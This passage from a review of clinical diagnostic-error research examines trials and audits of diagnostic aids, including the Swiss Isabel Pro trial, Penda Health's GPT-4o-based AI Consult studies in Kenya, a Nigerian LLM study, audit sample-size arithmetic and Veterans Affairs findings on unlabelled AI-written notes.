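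*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the stage of disease at diagnosis as a clue to how long doctors had missed it. Its method, a hidden Markov model, assumes that each person is in one of three unseen states: healthy, early disease or late disease. The model uses people's test histories to estimate how quickly they move between states and how often doctors test them in each. It then estimates who would have received a diagnosis if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored group.

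The method works only if the disease never improves, the test is never wrong and early disease progresses at the same rate in everyone. If the disease progresses faster in one group, that group's late diagnoses will look like the result of too little testing. The method also assumes that doctors test people with late disease equally often in every group.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the correction to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 people. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test. Among people without diabetes, there were 1.55 cases for every one that an ordinary model predicted. Leaving sex, ethnicity and deprivation out of the model made no difference, because the diagnoses were still missing from the records. The correction brought the ratio of actual to predicted cases down to 1.01.

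That result is limited evidence, because the 1.55 and 1.01 both include cases that the hidden Markov model itself filled in. The simulations are a better test because the true answer is known. In them, the correction improved the ratio in the under-tested group from 1.34 to 1.01 when all the assumptions held, but only from 1.33 to 1.20 when the test missed 10 percent of early cases and 5 percent of late ones. The participants were from UK Biobank, so researchers could use the blood tests taken when they joined as a partial independent check.

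When a model is moved to another hospital, the patients may differ as well as the doctors' testing habits. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) found, using intensive care records, that correcting for only one of these differences can give a misleading estimate of how the model will perform.

Testing a random sample of patients requires fewer assumptions. Jeong and colleagues trained directly on blood results from a random 10 percent of their training participants. For diabetes and kidney disease, this worked as well as a correction, and for anaemia it worked better. A health system could do such blood tests fairly cheaply. It could not catheterise people at random to look for blocked arteries, so for heart attacks researchers will probably have to keep relying on later events and on differences between doctors.

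## Trials and audits of diagnostic aids

A model can do well on past records and still make no difference to patients, because doctors may ignore its advice or may already have thought of the right diagnosis. To measure its effect, researchers have to compare care with and without the aid and count the missed diagnoses in each group. Several trials have done this using the signs that triggers are used to find in old records, such as return visits and changed diagnoses.

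### A Swiss trial with a composite outcome

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) tested Isabel Pro, a program that lists possible diagnoses for the symptoms a doctor types in. The trial, DDx-BRO, included 1,204 patients in four Swiss emergency departments from June 2022 to June 2023. Each department alternated between periods with and without the program, in random order. Junior doctors took the patient's history, examined the patient and entered the findings, and study nurses reminded them if they forgot. The study of code distance later used these patients' data.

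A patient had a "diagnostic quality risk" if, during the 14-day follow-up, they died, received unscheduled medical care, had their diagnosis changed, or were unexpectedly moved from a ward to intensive care in the first 24 hours. The staff who assessed these outcomes did not know whether the doctor had used the program.

| Outcome | With the aid | Without the aid | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
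|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 100 of 559 (18%) | 119 of 645 (18%) | 0.96 (0.71–1.30) |
| Changed diagnosis | 41 of 556 (7%) | 60 of 640 (9%) | 0.73 (0.47–1.13) |
| Unscheduled care | 67 of 559 (12%) | 68 of 645 (11%) | 1.21 (0.84–1.74) |
| Death | 2 | 3 | |
| Move to intensive care | 0 | 1 | |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the aid. The differences in the two common components were in opposite directions and cancelled out in the total, though chance could explain both. Unscheduled care is also an ambiguous sign of a missed diagnosis, since a patient may come back because a careful doctor told her to return if the pain got worse.

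The program was meant to make doctors consider more diagnoses, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Doctors recorded no alternative to their main diagnosis for 79 percent of patients with the program and 78 percent without it. A senior doctor also discussed every patient before discharge, which probably left fewer mistakes for the program to catch.

### How closely the score tracks missed diagnoses

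To check the composite score, two emergency consultants used the Revised Safer Dx Instrument to review the full records of 50 patients with a positive score and 50 with a negative one, without knowing the scores. They found missed opportunities in 54 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second. We can scale these rates up to the whole trial.

| | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|
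| Patients in the trial | 219 | 985 |
| Records reviewed | 50 | 50 |
| Missed opportunities found | 27 | 2 |
| Estimated missed opportunities in the trial | 118 | 39 |

Among the reviewed records, the score picked up 27 of 29 missed opportunities (93 percent). Across the whole trial, its sensitivity was closer to 75 percent (118 of about 158), because far more patients had a negative score than a positive one. The estimate of 39 missed opportunities among patients with negative scores rests on two charts, and sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 5 to 135. The score's specificity was about 90 percent.

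An imperfect outcome makes a real benefit look smaller. If the score is equally accurate in both groups, it shrinks any difference in missed opportunities by a factor of

sensitivity + specificity − 1 ≈ 0.75 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.65

If the aid had prevented a quarter of the missed opportunities, reducing them from 13 to 10 percent of patients, the share of patients with a positive score would have fallen only from about 18 to 16 percent. Hautz and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a drop of five percentage points. At the lower end of their interval, about 14 percent of patients would have a positive score, which would mean that the aid had roughly halved missed opportunities. The trial shows no sign of a benefit, but it can't rule out a fairly large one.

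### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that gives clinicians feedback during a visit. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built it on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Whenever a clinician finished a field in the record, the tool checked the entry and showed green for no concern, yellow for advice, or red for a serious problem that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

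Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. It ran in a "shadow mode" for the others, logging its responses without showing them. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025.

A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main study period, diagnostic errors were 16 percent less common with the tool (95 percent interval, 6.9 to 24.2) and treatment errors were 13 percent less common. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that these errors fell from about 35 percent of visits to 29 percent.

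Both rates are far above the 4.3 percent that reviewers found in English general practice, perhaps because the Kenyan scale also covered secondary diagnoses such as anaemia. The raters agreed poorly on whether a diagnostic error had occurred (kappa 0.23), worse than in any of the chart-review studies compared earlier. If the raters' mistakes were random and equally common in both groups, those mistakes would tend to hide a real benefit rather than create a false one.

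The difference in note length is more worrying. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and the raters could give credit only for what was in the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

The raters also found diagnostic errors in 20.5 percent of visits where the tool's last comment on the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2 percent where it was red. Given how often the raters disagreed, some of the errors in green visits were probably not real, but a clinic that reviewed only the red visits would miss many real errors.

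Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. Unplanned return visits were almost equally common in the two groups, at 6.0 and 6.2 percent.

Korom and colleagues also found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9 percent) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3 percent). Presumably some patients went elsewhere for an antibiotic that a clinician had rightly refused to prescribe. An aid that reduced unnecessary prescribing could therefore increase visits to other clinics and score worse on a measure based on those visits.

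### Better notes, but no clear change in outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but stricter test that followed almost immediately. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with fewer than 1 percent. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death. Two family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

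Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.08). Uneven numbers at individual clinics could account for the reversal. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. Because the estimate changes direction with adjustment, it is weak evidence of a benefit.

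The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent. But the physicians who read 2,000 of the notes were clearly more likely to rate the diagnosis as appropriate in the AI group (odds ratio 1.74). Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of better care. It could also be that the tool improved the notes more than the care, or that better diagnoses rarely change what happens in the next 14 days.

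*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, compared these explanations more directly. Health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

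The health workers changed the diagnosis in 41 percent of cases and the prescriptions in 54 percent. Yet the physicians who had seen the patients judged that a diagnosis was missing from about 43 percent of plans both before and after the changes. In a selected group of 59 patients, academic physicians who read only the notes found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after the changes. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

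Much of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the on-site physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up an aggressive treatment. Either way, a study that relied only on people reading notes would have reported a much larger benefit.

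Abaluck and colleagues also offered laboratory tests to patients with relevant symptoms, which gave them an outcome that didn't depend on anyone's judgement. About 11 percent of the adults in the anaemia comparison had an abnormal result. The health workers had failed to order the test for about nine in ten of these patients, both before and after reading the model's advice, but the advice increased the share of patients for whom they ordered an unneeded anaemia test from 8 to 13 percent. The physicians on site had missed just as many cases of anaemia before they saw the results, so comparing the health workers' decisions with the physicians' initial plans would not have revealed the problem.

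### Auditing an aid that clears most visits

A hospital that already uses an aid may not be able to run a trial, but it can audit the aid's decisions. Suppose an aid that warns of serious disease screens 10,000 emergency visits, flags 500 and clears 9,500. Doctors will soon complain about false alarms among the 500. Any patients the aid missed are among the 9,500, and no one will review most of those visits.

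The auditors pick 300 cleared visits at random, review them and find no missed diagnoses. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

So the aid could still be missing up to about 1 percent of the cleared patients, or 95 people. Dividing 3 by the number of visits reviewed gives this upper limit approximately. If the auditors also confirmed 100 real cases among the flagged visits, the aid's sensitivity could be anywhere from 51 percent (100/195) to 100 percent. To bring the upper limit down to 10 missed patients, the auditors would have to review nearly 3,000 cleared visits.

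This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognise only 71 percent, as in the test of the original Safer Dx form, the upper limit rises to about 1.4 percent, or 133 patients.

An audit that finds no harm can be misleading, as Penda's experience shows. Before the 2025 study, its quality team reviewed 100 responses from an earlier version of AI Consult. It could not assess one and found none of the other 99 harmful. By the same calculation, that result allows a rate of up to about 3 percent. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports actively harmful advice in 7.8 percent of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. At that rate, a random sample of 99 would contain no harmful advice only about three times in 10,000. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards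 or seen different cases, and a larger sample would not have corrected for either.

Auditors can save work by reviewing a larger share of the cleared visits that look suspicious, such as those followed by a return visit or a changed diagnosis, and then weighting the results as in the Boston inpatient study. They still need to review some visits without such signs, because those accounted for an estimated quarter of the missed opportunities in DDx-BRO.

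The reviewers should not know whether the aid flagged a visit, since a red warning could make them look harder for an error. This means removing the aid's output from the record, including any text that a clinician pasted into the notes. Reviewers may still be able to guess. In the Nigerian study, physicians did somewhat better than chance at guessing which plan the model had influenced, and they gave higher ratings to plans they believed it had influenced. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results, but an audit should record reviewers' guesses so that someone can check whether they affected its findings.

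The auditors also need to choose the follow-up period before they see any results, so that they can't set it at seven days to exclude a missed stroke found on the ninth. Fourteen days suits many infections and abdominal emergencies, while a missed cancer may take months to appear. The period should be the same for flagged and cleared patients, and the auditors should telephone those who never return. DDx-BRO classed patients it could not reach as having no diagnostic quality risk unless their records indicated otherwise. It lost 9 percent of the control group and 6 percent of the aid group to follow-up, which may have made the control group look slightly better than it was.

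Combined results can hide a failure in one group of patients. If only 30 of the 300 cleared visits involved patients over 80, finding no misses among them would still be consistent with a miss rate of almost 10 percent in that age group. A hospital that wants to establish the 1 percent limit for one group has to review about 300 cleared visits from that group.

Small groups also produce chance findings. In DDx-BRO, changed diagnoses were less common with the aid than without it among women (7 percent against 13) but not among men (7 percent against 6). Hautz and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, but the evidence that the effect differed by sex was borderline (p = 0.045), and they present it as a question for further research. An audit that splits its results by age, sex, language and ethnicity will find several such differences by chance, so it should report the number of patients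 in each group and check any surprising result on new visits.

### How an aid changes its own evidence

Suppose the dizzy woman's doctor had used an aid that warned of a stroke on 3 March. He orders a scan, finds a small stroke and starts treatment, and she never has the second stroke. Her record then contains no emergency admission on 12 March, so an auditor who checks warnings only against later emergencies would count the warning as a false alarm.

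The effect can be large. If 100 of the 500 flagged patients would have had an emergency without the warning, and treatment prevents 60 of these, only 40 emergencies appear in the records. The aid's positive predictive value then appears to be 8 percent instead of 20. Retraining the model on these records will lower its risk estimates for such patients, and the new version may stop warning about them.

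Counting diseases found at the first visit avoids this mistake but brings back the problem of selective labels, and the aid now influences which patients doctors test.

Penda's shadow mode gets around both problems because it records which visits the tool would have flagged but hides the warnings, so they cannot affect care. But some hidden warnings concern patients in danger. One patient in the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the tool had silently raised several red alerts. Korom and colleagues judged that the alerts might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. A hospital can more easily justify a silent period before it introduces an aid, when nobody yet knows whether the warnings are useful.

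Clinicians also learn from an aid. During the Kenyan study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group, but stayed at 45 to 50 percent in the other group. If clinicians make fewer mistakes before they see the tool's response, a larger share of its remaining warnings may be false. An audit from the first month may therefore be out of date a year later, even if the software hasn't changed.

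Diagnostic aids also change the record that reviewers read. In the 2024 Kenyan records, 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes, where a reader would normally take them for the clinician's own decisions. A reviewer may also conclude that a doctor considered a stroke when he only accepted the software's thorough list of possible diagnoses.

Using language models as reviewers could make this worse. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the Kenyan notes. Treatment errors were 21.5 percent less common with the tool in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1 percent less common in o3's, compared with 12.7 percent in the physicians' ratings. The models agreed with the physicians at least as well as the physicians agreed with each other, so their ratings were not obviously bad. But clinicians in the AI group had revised their notes to satisfy another OpenAI model, which Korom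 and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the effect.

### Untraceable notes at Veterans Affairs

An auditor can account for software-written text only if it is marked in the record. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the VA, whose records supplied much of the research on triggers, has no way to identify such text.

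VA staff can use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. They paste in clinical details with an instruction, or prompt, most often to draft a note or summarise a patient's care. Of 135 prompts in an internal sharing application, 79 were clinical. The VA did not centrally evaluate these prompts or the text they produced. It also could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work, so nobody can calculate how often the tools lead to errors.

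The inspectors also found little coordination between the offices promoting AI and the VA's National Center for Patient Safety. Staff could report errors through the usual incident system, but it had no category for AI. The VA Office of Inspector General points out that without labels on AI-written notes, the VA can't readily detect or investigate patterns of error. The lack of labels also affects chart review of any kind, since a reviewer who finds double vision missing from a note can't tell whether the doctor never asked about it or the software left it out.

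The VA had imposed stricter requirements on Ambient AI Scribe, which also drafts clinical notes. It classed that tool as "high-impact", which meant it needed testing before use and human oversight. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the responsibility of individual users. The comparison is unconvincing for a tool that writes part of the medical record, because the next doctor will read the text without seeing the prompt or knowing how carefully anyone checked it.

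The VA Office of Inspector General had already warned of a potential safety risk in a January 2026 memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The VA responded by improving communication between the offices and working to add AI-related events to its reporting system. The June report recommended defining which clinical uses are allowed, considering whether to apply the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and making AI part of routine safety monitoring. The VA agreed with the last two recommendations and accepted the first in principle. The inspectors still listed all three as open in July 2026.

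### Monitoring rules after release

The "high-impact" category comes from a 2025 White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to identify such uses of AI and manage their risks. The memorandum applies to the VA but not to private hospitals. For private hospitals, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance in 2025. It recommends continuing quality monitoring, bias assessments and confidential reporting of AI-related safety events.

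The US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their products. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages, also requires a monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems.

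Incident reports miss errors that nobody notices, whether software or a doctor made them. A manufacturer could instead follow up a random sample of the patients its software cleared, but it would need help from the hospital, which holds their records and telephone numbers.
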